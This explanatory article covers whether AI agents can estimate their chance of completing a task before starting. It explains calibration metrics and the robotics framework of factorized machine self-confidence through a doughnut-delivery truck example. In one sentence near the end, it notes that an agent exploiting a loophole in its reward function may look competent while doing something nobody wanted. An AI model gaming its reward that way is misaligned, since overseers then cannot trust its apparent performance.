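# Can AI agents reliably judge in advance whether they can complete a task?

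## What a pre-task estimate is and how its accuracy is measured

A pre-task estimate is a judgement, made before work starts, of how likely an agent is to complete a task or how well it will do so. The agent may be a robot or a language-model agent, which is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and seeing their results. An estimate that the agent computes or states about itself is called a self-assessment. A separate program can also produce the estimate, from a simulation or from records of earlier tasks. In either case, a person can use the estimate before there is a result to inspect.

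*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example throughout, in which an autonomous truck has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A human dispatcher, who has no control over the driving and no detailed knowledge of the software, can approve the run or cancel it before it starts. An engineering manager deciding whether to give a bug to a coding agent or a colleague faces much the same choice. Either person can make the mistake of approving a run that fails, which loses the cargo or a day's work, or of cancelling one that would have succeeded, which leaves a capable machine idle.

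A pre-task estimate means little until someone has defined success. Competence is how well an agent can do a given task in given conditions, measured against a stated standard that comes from outside the agent. For the truck, the standard could be a delivery time, a minimum rate of successful runs or a tolerable share of damaged doughnuts. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues use a similar definition of competence, which they call proficiency. It covers the probability and extent of success, within a time limit and across a set of environmental variations, relative to the standards of the context. An 80% chance that the truck arrives is a different estimate from an 80% chance that it arrives by noon with the cargo intact, and a study that scores one by the standard for the other will record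 errors the agent didn't make.

### Before, during and after

Robotics papers classify assessments as a priori (before the task), in situ (during it) or post hoc (after it). Each type informs a different decision. The dispatcher needs an estimate beforehand to approve or cancel the trip, and may need a new one if a road turns out to be closed along the way. An assessment after the trip can show whether the truck needs better software.

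An estimate made before a task can go out of date during it. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives the example of a semi-autonomous search-and-rescue robot in a disaster area, where falling debris or an unexpected obstacle can make the original estimate useless within minutes. The robot could recompute its estimate continually, but that wastes computing power when nothing relevant has changed, and some robots don't have enough computing power to do it.

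An agent's accuracy in judging its success midway through a task or after finishing it is weak evidence that it could have predicted that success at the outset. Midway through, the agent has already seen which steps went wrong, and afterward it can examine the finished product.

Confidence in a single answer also differs from a pre-task estimate, and cannot stand in for one even when it is accurate. A classifier that labels an object in a camera image, or a language model that answers a factual question, can attach a probability to an answer that already exists, but a whole task has steps whose inputs nobody has yet seen. The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task needs twenty correct steps, each independent of the others, with no chance to repair an error. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 90%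 a step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. This calculation is only a guide, because real agents can often notice a mistake and go back, and real errors tend to come in clusters.

### Models of a task

Much of the robotics work models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the doughnut example, a state records where the truck and the gang are. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The rewards express the designers' goals as numbers. Israelsen and colleagues use illustrative values of −100 for each time step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck and +1,000 if the truck arrives uncaught.

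A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. A program known as a solver looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the total is

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. For large problems, the solver can find only an approximately optimal policy.

Given a model and a policy, an agent can in principle make a pre-task estimate by simulating the task many times under the policy and counting how often the outcome meets the standard. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework developed by Israelsen and colleagues, starts from simulations of this kind. However, the simulated runs come from the agent's own model of the task, so any error in the model carries over to the estimate. If the gang now waits in ambush at difficult junctions but in the model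 it always gives chase, even a thousand simulated runs will all repeat that mistake. Israelsen and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's perceived competence from its actual competence, and hold that only comparing forecasts with performance can connect the two.

The same terms apply loosely to language-model agents. The state would include the files and the conversation so far, and an action might be a command or an edit. But there is usually no written table of transition probabilities to simulate from, so the estimate has to come from another source, such as a number the model outputs when prompted. Researchers can compare forecasts with outcomes in the same way whatever the source, so they can use the same measures for robots and language models.

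### How robotics came to the question

Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues introduced the term "machine self-confidence" in *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* (2015), which considered what to show an operator. According to Israelsen and Ahmed's survey *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), they proposed a "trust annunciator panel" with several indicators of uncertainty. The panel was meant to show how uncertainty in the sensors and the planning algorithm would affect the quality of their output and, in turn, the mission. An untrained operator would struggle to work out these effects alone.

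Designers used their expertise to code the panel's values by hand for each system. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) point out in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that this burdens experts, who have to assign a value in advance for every scenario the machine might meet. An operator most needs the warning in scenarios that no expert foresaw. Israelsen and Ahmed's framework instead computes the values from information the machine has once it has set up and solved its planning problem.

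In January 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). According to DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme aimed to develop machine-learning systems that continually assess their own performance and report it to human teammates in an easily understood form. The programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars for a trip at night in the rain. One car reports that it distinguishes people from inanimate objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but has done the task fewer than 100 times.

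The example rightly pairs each rate with the amount of experience behind it. On the statistics alone, the second car would probably still be the better choice, because 99 correct out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval that starts near 95%, while 900 out of 1,000 gives one that ends near 92%. But the rates cover only single acts of recognition. The rider wants to know how the trip will go, which depends on many such acts as well as on braking, route planning and the behaviour of other drivers.

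Work under the programme moved towards whole tasks. Draper, an engineering company, describes a simulated mission in which an uncrewed aircraft had to collect data from a radio tower without being detected by an adversary. Its competence was assessed in terms of detections, data collected, battery life and environmental conditions. DARPA also required its research teams to specify how they would validate such assessments. Israelsen and colleagues list the metrics, which included coverage (whether the assessment captures everything that influences competence), correctness (whether the effect of each influence is known), fidelity (whether the predicted levels are accurate) and reliability (whether the agent keeps to the level it stated). The programme has since ended, according to DARPA's *CAML* page.

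In 2022 Norton and colleagues described self-assessment as part of a longer exchange between a robot and a person. The robot assesses itself and communicates the result, the person interprets it and responds, and the robot takes in the response, after which the cycle can start again. For example, a robot that has to lift a bin of screws might say that it will probably drop the bin. If the person asks why, the robot has to give a fuller account. Each stage has its own metrics, because a correct estimate may not help a person who misreads it.

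There are thirteen metrics for the first stage alone, and three of them directly concern estimates made in advance. *Alignment of uncertainty and performance* is the correlation between how uncertain a model's output is and how well the robot then performs. *Risk-averse reward* adds points for correct decisions, deducts them for wrong ones and sets a separate value for declining to decide, so a robot scores highest by declining the tasks it would fail. An *accuracy-versus-rejection curve* plots performance on accepted tasks against the share of tasks rejected. Norton and colleagues offer the metrics as a starting point and concede that some lack robust experimental validation. None of the thirteen directly measures whether tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time.

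### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

That question concerns calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Measuring it requires collecting many tasks with similar estimates and comparing those estimates with the share of tasks that succeeded. One task is not enough, because a task with a 70% chance of success will fail three times in ten.

Let an agent attempt N tasks. Write pᵢ for the estimate on task i, and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Overconfidence is the mean estimate minus the actual success rate:

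Overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

A negative value means underconfidence. The value is an average over all tasks, so it can hide errors when estimates that are too high on some tasks cancel out estimates that are too low on others.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading in terms of pairs. Take every pair made of one success and one failure, and count the share in which the success had the higher estimate, with ties counted half:

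AUROC = (W + T/2) / (S × F)

S and F are the numbers of successes and failures, W is the number of pairs in which the success got the higher estimate, and T is the number of pairs with tied estimates. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than guessing.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

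Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. It is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

Suppose an agent completes 40 of 50 easy tasks and 10 of 50 hard ones, after estimating a 90% chance of success on each easy task and 70% on each hard one. Its mean estimate is 80% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Pairing each of the 50 successes with each of the 50 failures gives 2,500 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in the 1,600 pairs that match an easy success with a hard failure, the same estimate in 800 pairs, and the lower estimate in 100. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (1,600 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.80. For the Brier score, the squared errors total 40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² = 8.5 on the easy tasks and 10 × 0.3² + 40 × 0.7² = 20.5 on the hard ones, so the score is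 (8.5 + 20.5) / 100 = 0.29.

The table compares this agent with three other sets of estimates for the same tasks and outcomes.

| Estimate for easy / hard tasks | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 70% (the agent's own) | 30 points | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 50% / 50% (constant) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% / 20% (corrected) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 20% / 80% (reversed) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

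The constant forecast has a better Brier score than the agent, even though it contains no information about which task to choose. It is also calibrated, in that half the tasks it rated at 50% succeeded. The corrected forecast keeps the agent's ranking but replaces its probabilities with the true success rates, which nearly halves the Brier score and leaves AUROC unchanged. The reversed forecast shows the danger of relying on averages, because its average overconfidence is zero but it would mislead anyone who used it.

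The agent's score of 0.29 is the sum of two parts. Within each group, the expected squared error is the squared gap between the estimate and the success rate, plus the success rate times the failure rate. The gaps are 10 and 50 percentage points, and their squares average 0.13. A record of past results could remove this part of the error by correcting the estimates. The second part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both groups, and reducing it requires new information about which tasks within a group will succeed.

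An estimate can thus be "reliable" in at least two senses. The agent's estimates are reliable for ranking. A supervisor with room for only half the tasks should take the ones the agent rated at 90%, and 80% of those will succeed. The estimates are unreliable as probabilities, because the hard tasks rated at 70% fail four times out of five. The constant forecast is reliable as a probability but doesn't help rank tasks. "Reliable" can also describe how well the agent performs the task, regardless of its estimates. Israelsen and colleagues stress that the Brier score doesn't measure this, since a robot that always fails and always predicts failure gets a perfect score of 0.

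The robotics metrics differ in the same way. In the example, an accuracy-versus-rejection curve starts at 50% with no tasks rejected and reaches 80% once the hard half is rejected. The curve is the same for the agent's own estimates and the corrected ones because it depends only on the order of the tasks. The correlation between estimate and outcome is also 0.6 for both. Risk-averse reward can distinguish the two sets of estimates. If the agent gains one point for each success, loses one for each failure, and can decline any task it estimates at below 50%, it scores zero with its own estimates, because it accepts every task, and 30 with the corrected ones, because it accepts only the easy tasks.

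All of these measures depend on the mix of tasks, which makes it risky to compare studies. On the 50 easy tasks alone, the same agent has an overconfidence of 10 points, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.50, because it gives all of them the same estimate. A Brier score is therefore best compared with the score from always forecasting the average success rate on the same tasks. Small samples also add noise. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 6 points. In live use, cancelled tasks have no outcome to record. A company that runs only the tasks its agent rates highly has results for only those tasks, which are much like the easy half of the example, so it can hardly tell whether the low ratings were right.

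### Trust and reliance

An accurate estimate helps a supervisor only if it changes what the supervisor does. The literature uses the terms "trust" and "reliance" loosely. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) defines trust as a person's willingness to depend on an agent, which is subjective and rests partly on the person's beliefs about the agent's competence and predictability. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, whether that is delegating, approving, taking over or cancelling. Trust and reliance can differ. A dispatcher may distrust the truck but approve the run because there is no other vehicle, or may trust it but cancel because the cargo is valuable.

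Some studies measure reliance but call it trust. The survey *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which people searched a building for victims with a robot that they could drive by hand or leave to act on its own. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and used the time people spent at each level of autonomy as their measure of trust. It is useful to know that this time changed with reliability, but the time measures how people behaved rather than how much they trusted the robot.

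More trust in a machine, or more reliance on it, is not in itself an improvement. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* describes a memory experiment in which some participants had a highly reliable decision aid and others had a highly unreliable one. They tended to trust the reliable aids too little and the unreliable ones too much, though their trust matched the aid's reliability better with experience. Researchers also call this match "calibration", but it concerns the person's trust and is separate from the calibration of the machine's probabilities.

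Appropriate reliance depends on the stakes. Suppose a success gains g, a failure loses c, and not assigning the task has a value of zero whether or not the agent would have succeeded. Assigning the task is then worthwhile on average when the agent's chance of success exceeds c / (g + c). If a failure loses as much as a success gains, this threshold is 50%; if it loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%. In the 100-task example, a supervisor with either threshold should assign only the easy tasks. A supervisor who takes the agent's estimates at face value does this at 75%, because the agent gives 90% for easy tasks and 70% for hard ones. At 50%, the same supervisor assigns every task, and 40 of the 50 hard ones fail. Overconfidence leads to the wrong decision when the threshold falls between the stated chance of success and the true one.

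A study can detect appropriate reliance only if it counts both how often people send the agent when they should and how often they hold back when they should. A display that makes people approve more runs of every kind raises the first count but lowers the second. Whether people should send the agent depends on the chance of success given what was knowable at the time. Ten of the 50 easy tasks will fail even though the supervisor was right to approve them, and counting those ten as overreliance would teach people to cancel runs they should approve.

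## Factorized self-confidence: simulating the task and rating the planner

A dispatcher who has to approve or cancel the doughnut run needs a rating of the truck's chances before it leaves. FaMSeC provides up to five such ratings, which Israelsen and colleagues call factors, because a run can fail for different reasons. The truck may be pursuing the wrong goal, its model of the gang may be wrong, its planner may have stopped searching too early, or the road network may have no safe route.

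| Factor | What it rates | In the delivery example | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the planner's task matches what the user wants | Do the rewards weigh speed against capture as the dispatcher would? | Proposal only |
| Model quality | Whether the model predicts what the agent then observes | Does the gang move as the model predicts? | Partial |
| Solver quality | How good the policy is, taking the model as correct | Did the planner search far enough ahead? | Formula and simulations |
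| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely outcomes meet a required minimum | How often, and by how much, does the truck beat its deadline? | Formula and simulations |
| Past experience | What earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest | Have other trucks had trouble on these roads? | Proposal only |

Outcome assessment and solver quality came first because they need only quantities that a planner generates anyway, such as simulated rewards. The other three factors concern the choice of goals and model, where there is less to measure. Rating alignment, for example, requires checking whether the states, actions and rewards leave out anything the dispatcher cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can do this. In a partial implementation of model quality, a robot compares its observations with its model's predictions. In their 2022 overview, Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge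 that the work on outcome assessment and solver quality assumes the other factors are ideal, as if the robot understood its user perfectly and had a perfect model of the task.

*Machine Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-Analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an athlete to explain how the two implemented factors, solver quality and outcome assessment, differ. A very able athlete (high solver quality) may know that the score makes a win almost impossible (low outcome assessment). An unskilled athlete may also be naive, in which case his prediction of the result is unreliable.

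An overall rating would have to combine the factors. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting them side by side or reporting only the worst. To report only the worst, someone would first have to decide which values on the two scales are equally bad, because outcome assessment runs from −1 to 1 and solver quality from 0 to 2.

### Outcome assessment, step by step

The agent starts by simulating the task many times under its policy and recording a number z for each run. In the delivery example, z is the total reward without discounting. A person then sets z*, the lowest acceptable value of z. From these the agent computes two averages, both taken over all the runs. The upper partial moment, U, is the mean excess above z*, where a run that falls short counts as zero. The lower partial moment, L, is the mean shortfall below z*, where a run that clears the minimum counts as zero. The ratio U/L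 can be anything from zero to infinity, so a last step maps it to a fixed range:

Score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score is −1 if some runs fall short of the minimum and none exceed it, 1 if some exceed it and none fall short, and 0 if the excess and shortfall are equal. The full formula raises U and L to a power k, which makes the scale steeper or flatter around zero. Israelsen and colleagues plot the score for k = 1, the value used here.

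With the rewards given earlier (−100 for each step on the road, +1,000 for arriving, −1,000 for capture), a minimum of z* = 0 means the truck must arrive within ten steps. Its total is 600 if it arrives after four steps, −200 if it arrives after twelve, and −1,400 if the gang catches it after four. On one typical map, Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs under an optimal policy. The totals formed two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. Captures were slightly more common, and the score was negative. No policy could have done better on average, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the map rather than a fault in the planning.

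They also compared three maps of decreasing difficulty, with 1,000 simulated runs on each. On the hardest map, the truck could not reach its destination without being caught, and the score was −1. The next map had a few routes, but success still depended on the gang making moves that favoured the truck, and the score stayed low. The easiest map had several routes and several ways to escape, and its score was much higher.

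The planner maximizes expected reward, but reporting that average would hide the spread of outcomes, including the worst ones. The average is also hard to interpret, because designers can rescale the rewards in infinitely many ways without changing how the truck drives. Israelsen and colleagues instead took the ratio U/L from finance, where analysts use it to rate investments by their gains and losses around a target. They argue that it suits human readers because people tend to judge uncertain prospects by gains and losses from a reference point, as Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory holds. The theory also holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but the score weighs them equally, so an excess of 10 offsets a shortfall of 10.

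The sign of the score depends only on whether the mean outcome is above the minimum, z*, because U − L equals the mean outcome minus z*. The spread of outcomes affects how far the score is from zero. Suppose the truck arrives after four steps in 60% of runs and the gang catches it after four steps in the other 40%. Then U is 360, L is 560 and the score is −0.22, even though the truck is more likely to succeed than to fail.

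Israelsen and colleagues also want a policy with a higher expected reward to get a higher score, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. For example, a policy that earns 10 on every run scores 1, while one that earns 100 on nine runs out of ten and loses 10 on the tenth scores 0.98, although its average reward is 89. A cautious dispatcher may well prefer the first policy, but the planner would rank the second higher because it ranks policies by expected reward.

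### Why a score of 2/3 can mean a 50% chance

If an agent's task ends in either +25 or −5 with equal probability, and z* is 0, the true chance of success is 50%. The mean excess is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the mean shortfall is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the ratio is 5 and the score is 10/15, or 2/3. A reader could easily mistake this score for a 67% chance of success, or convert it from the −1 to 1 scale to a percentage and conclude that the chance is 83%.

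The chance stays at 50% for any minimum between the two outcomes, while the score moves across the scale. At z* = 10 the score is 0, and at z* = 20 it is −2/3. Many other combinations of chance, gain and loss also give 2/3:

| Chance of success | Outcome of a success | Outcome of a failure | U/L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +95 | −1 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 50% | +25 | −5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 83% | +10 | −10 | 5 | 0.67 |
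| 99% | +10 | −198 | 5 | 0.67 |

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score can come from likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or from the reverse. They suggest computing the score for a range of minimums, which gives a profile of the agent instead of a single figure. Another option is to square each excess and shortfall before averaging, so that large ones count for more. Squaring separates some of the cases in the table, but the +25 or −5 agent then scores 0.92, which is even further from its chance of success.

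They also don't intend the score to be a probability. Engineers have more confidence in a design that exceeds its requirements by a wide margin, and a plan that is very likely to succeed may be likely to succeed only barely. This is a good reason to look at margins, but the score records them imperfectly. If every simulated run clears the minimum, the score is 1 whether the runs clear it by 1 point or by 1,000. A truck that always arrives one step before its deadline scores the same as one that always arrives with half its time to spare, though a single unexpected delay would make only the first late.

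The agent can also overrate itself if it simulates too few runs to encounter rare, large losses. In the last row of the table, one run in a hundred ends in a loss of 198. A batch of 100 simulated runs has a 37% chance of containing no such loss, and the agent would then give itself a score of 1 instead of 0.67. With 1,000 runs, this almost never happens.

Translating the score into words can make the misreading worse. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) computed scores from 100 simulated runs per map and reported them to users as one of five grades. Scores below −0.75 were "very bad", −0.75 to −0.25 "bad", −0.25 to 0.25 "fair", 0.25 to 0.75 "good", and above 0.75 "very good". "Fair" was explained as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. But the agent in the +25 or −5 example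 has exactly that chance and would be rated "good", while an agent that gains 1 point in 99% of runs and loses 99 points in the rest would be rated "fair".

Conlon and colleagues' formula is also unusable as printed. They set the minimum reward at 0 and divide the average contribution of the positive rewards by that of the negative ones without reversing the negative sign, so the ratio can never be above 0. The rest of the formula turns any such ratio into a score of at least 0. A robot certain to fail would score 0, or "fair", and no robot could be rated "bad". This is presumably a misprint, as the paper defines grades down to −1. The formula above comes from the framework paper, which Israelsen and colleagues published in a journal in December 2025.

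### Scores that do convert to probabilities

For tasks that simply succeed or fail, Israelsen and colleagues recommend a variant that ignores the size of the excess or shortfall. Every run that clears the minimum counts as one success, and every run that misses it as one failure. If p is the share of successes, the ratio becomes the odds p/(1 − p), and the score reduces to

(p − (1 − p)) / (p + (1 − p)) = 2p − 1

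A score of 0.4 then means a 70% chance of success, and the +25 or −5 agent correctly gets 0. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed used this variant, the Omega ratio, with agents that had learned their models of the task by deep reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of score suit different supervisors. A dispatcher can recover p from the success/failure score and compare it with the threshold set by the stakes. A threshold of 75%, for example, corresponds to a score of 0.5. The margin-based score already includes gains and losses. If z measures the dispatcher's actual gains and losses, and cancelling is worth z*, the run is worth approving on average whenever the score is positive. However, the rewards in the delivery example are illustrative, and designers often tune rewards to make a machine drive well. They may have chosen −1,000 for a capture because it produced sensible routes, regardless of what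 a lost truck costs the company.

A single total also mixes goals that a dispatcher may want to keep apart. In the delivery example, the penalty for each step on the road pushes the optimal policy towards riskier routes. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the score therefore mainly reflects the truck's ability to arrive quickly and says little about its ability to evade the gang. They describe an extension, generalized outcome assessment, in which a person ranks the possible results and the agent works with the ranks. The ranks are whole numbers z, P(z) is the share of simulated runs that end in each result, and z* is the lowest acceptable rank:

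Ratio = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z) for z ≥ z*, divided by Σ (z* − z) P(z) for z < z*

Suppose the dispatcher gives rank 0 to a capture, 1 to a late delivery with damaged doughnuts, 2 to a late delivery with the doughnuts intact, and 3 to a delivery on time and intact. She accepts rank 2 or better. If the simulated shares are 20%, 10%, 30% and 40%, the upper sum is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1 and the lower sum is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The ratio is 2.2 and the score is 0.38. With only two ranks, success and failure, the ratio again equals the odds of success.

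With ranking, the dispatcher doesn't have to assign a value to a damaged doughnut, but the score treats the gaps between ranks as equal. It also depends on how finely she divides the outcomes. If she splits the top rank into "early" and "on time", with 20% of runs in each, the score rises to 0.44 although the truck's prospects haven't changed. The chance of an acceptable result is 70% under both rankings, so it would be sensible to report that figure alongside the score. The ranked score can also be used during a task. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) recomputed it partway through simulated deliveries.

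### Solver quality: comparing the planner with a stronger one

Outcome assessment takes the truck's policy as given, good or bad. On a large map, the truck doesn't have time to find the best policy, so it relies on an approximate method such as Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates many sequences of moves from the truck's current position and chooses the next move with the highest estimated reward. Its search depth is the number of moves it looks ahead.

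Israelsen and colleagues rate such a program against a reference solver (which they call a "trusted" solver) that has more computing time or memory than the truck can spare. The optimal policy would be the natural standard, but a truck that had it could simply follow it. Engineers run the reference solver in advance on training maps and record its rewards. They then train a surrogate model to predict, from a few features of a new map, the mean and spread of the rewards the reference solver would earn there. Before a delivery, the truck only has to simulate its own policy and compare the rewards with that prediction. The idea comes from research on empirical hardness models, which use a problem's features to predict how long an algorithm will take to solve it.

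The comparison uses rewards because the policies are hard to compare directly. Tree search considers only some of the positions the truck can reach from its current one, while an exact method assigns an action to every position on the map. But any policy can be simulated, whatever program produced it, and the resulting rewards can be compared.

For the delivery problem, Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections and trained the surrogate on 341 of them. They dropped the other 159 because the roads were too dense for a person to read easily, or because the truck started too close to its destination or to the gang. The surrogate consisted of two small neural networks, one predicting the mean reward and the other its spread. Their only inputs were the number of intersections and the probability that the truck goes down the road it has chosen. They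 left out the starting positions of the truck and the gang, which Israelsen and colleagues say probably matter. Two maps with 20 intersections and the same probability get the same prediction even if the gang starts near the truck on one and far away on the other, so a solver may look weak only because its map is hard.

The score itself starts from the Hellinger distance H, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For the reward distributions p_T of the reference solver and p_C of the truck's own solver, the candidate,

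H² = 1 − ∫ √(p_T(r) p_C(r)) dr

The distance has no direction, so the formula adds a sign to show which solver earns more on average. It also adds a scale factor f, which compares the difference between the mean rewards μ_C and μ_T with the whole range of rewards in the training data, from r_L to r_H:

f = |μ_C − μ_T| / (r_H − r_L)

M = sign(μ_C − μ_T) × √f × H

Solver quality = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M))

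A value of 1 means the candidate does as well as the reference. Values near 0 mean it does much worse, and values near 2 mean it does much better.

These equations correct two apparent errors in the framework paper. It defines the difference in means as μ_T − μ_C, which would give a weaker candidate the higher score. The 2019 paper by Israelsen and colleagues defines the difference correctly but omits the absolute value in f, so it requires the square root of a negative number whenever the candidate is worse. Both papers also divide M by 5 in the last formula, where the equation above multiplies it by 5. M lies between −1 and 1 as long as both means lie within the training range, so dividing by 5 would confine solver quality to values between about 0.90 and 1.10. Multiplying by 5 instead fits the value of 0.83 that both papers report in an experiment, and their statement that the scale should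 level off near M = ±1.

Suppose the reference solver earns 500 on average, the candidate earns 300, and both have a standard deviation of 200. If the rewards follow normal distributions, H is 0.34. With a training range of 4,000, f is 0.05, M is −0.077 and solver quality is 0.81. With a training range of 400, the same difference matters more, and solver quality drops to 0.46. Without the scale factor, two solvers whose average rewards differed by one point in a thousand could look completely different if their rewards never overlapped.

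The formula treats spread in a questionable way. A difference in spread between the two distributions increases H, which moves the score further from 1 in whichever direction the means point. Erratic rewards therefore lower a candidate's score if its mean is below the reference's, which seems right, but raise it if its mean is slightly above. If the means are equal, the score is exactly 1, even if one solver delivers steadily and the other alternates between great success and capture. The normal approximation adds to the problem because delivery rewards tend to fall into two clusters, and Israelsen and colleagues admit that the approximation can be poor.

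### The search-depth experiments

Israelsen and colleagues tested whether solver quality tracks real differences between planners by varying the search depth on two maps. They simulated the reference solver directly, without the surrogate. On a map with 13 intersections, they compared depths from 1 to 10 with a reference depth of 9. Solvers that looked 6 or more moves ahead did about as well as the reference, while those that looked 1 to 3 moves ahead did much worse.

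On a map with 45 intersections, the reference depth was 25, and the experiment covered every third depth from 1 to 28. Only depths 22 and 28 came close to the reference. Depths 7 and 10, on either side of the small map's reference depth, did very badly. An engineer who had tested the truck only on the small map would have had no warning of this. However, the two experiments also differed in the discount factor, the number of simulated sequences and a search setting, so map size may not explain the whole difference.

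The single-move solver scored 0.83 on the large map, well ahead of solvers with depths from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate solvers searched far enough ahead to detect the danger but not far enough to find a way past it. They delayed and collected a penalty for every step, while the single-move solver kept moving. If that is right, using more computation to search deeper can make a planner worse before it makes it better.

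Further experiments used the surrogate and varied how reliably the truck went where it steered. With a reference depth of 8, a solver of depth 3 did slightly better than the reference when the truck took its chosen road only 25% of the time, and slightly worse when it did so 75% of the time. A solver of depth 1 did moderately worse than the reference at 25% and much worse at 75%. This makes sense, because planning ahead is of little use when the truck rarely goes where it steers. Solver quality therefore depends on the task as well as the planner.

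A score of 1 is reassuring only if the reference is good. The 2019 paper notes that the reference may be optimal or abysmal, and that across all possible maps it will probably do very poorly on some. On such a map, a truck that matches its reference could still be almost certain to lose its cargo.

After settling the formulas, Israelsen and colleagues also plotted outcome assessment against solver quality for the 341 maps and marked whether one simulated attempt on each map succeeded. Successes were more common where both scores were high, though a few trucks got through on maps where both were low. This is encouraging evidence that the scores summarize the simulations properly. But the attempts used the same model and solver as the scores, so the plot doesn't show how well either score would work on a real road.

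### A planner that has not converged

On the easiest of the three maps, the truck had good prospects with a fully computed policy. Israelsen and colleagues then simulated the same map with a policy from a solver that had stopped before converging, when more computation would still have changed its answer. Every simulated run ended with a negative total, and the outcome assessment was −1.

The score of −1 was a correct forecast, because a truck that followed this policy would fail. But a dispatcher is likely to misjudge the cause. The hardest map, where no policy could have succeeded, also produced a score of −1, so she may conclude that the roads are impassable and cancel the run, when the truck needed more computing time. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting solver quality together with outcome assessment whenever the planner is approximate. When the outcome score is low,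 high solver quality points to a hard task, while low solver quality suggests trying a better planner first.

Outcome assessment describes the task fairly only if the policy is good, whereas solver quality doesn't depend on the outcome score. This distinction doesn't affect the decision of a dispatcher who can only approve or cancel, not give the truck more time.

### The agent that grades itself

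Errors in the model are harder to deal with, because every simulated run repeats them. Suppose the model gives the truck a 90% chance of escaping, but the gang has switched to ambushes and the true chance is 50%. With 1,000 simulated runs, the truck's estimate will usually fall within two percentage points of 90%. With 100,000 runs, it will usually fall within 0.2 points of 90%, which is more precise but no closer to 50%.

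Solver quality would not reveal the error either. The reference solver plans and earns its rewards in the same model as the truck's planner, so both prepare for a gang that chases the truck, and the planner can match its reference perfectly. One would therefore expect a competent planner with a wrong model to score high on both outcome and solver quality.

Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. They offer two replies from within the framework. First, the factors can be checked against one another. Outcome assessment depends on solver quality, and both depend on model quality, so a low rating for the model should cast doubt on a high score for the outcome. Second, the competence standard comes from outside the agent, so the agent can't lower it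 to suit itself.

The first reply would be strong if all five factors worked. The factors that could expose the ambushes are model quality and past experience. Past experience is still only a proposal, though Israelsen and colleagues describe how news of a change in the gang's tactics might reach the truck from its other deliveries or from another company's vehicles. Model quality, in its statistical form, needs records of completed tasks. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a truck has none before its first delivery on a new road network, so this check is missing when a dispatcher has the least information.

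An external standard addresses a different problem by fixing what counts as success, so the truck can't redefine a late delivery as a good one. But a dispatcher who requires delivery within ten steps will still receive a 90% estimate if the model contains no ambushes. If the standard consists only of rewards, it can fail even to define success properly, because an agent that exploits a loophole in its reward function may look highly competent while doing something nobody wanted. Israelsen and colleagues accept that both safeguards give limited protection, because most of the data still come from the agent's own version of the task.

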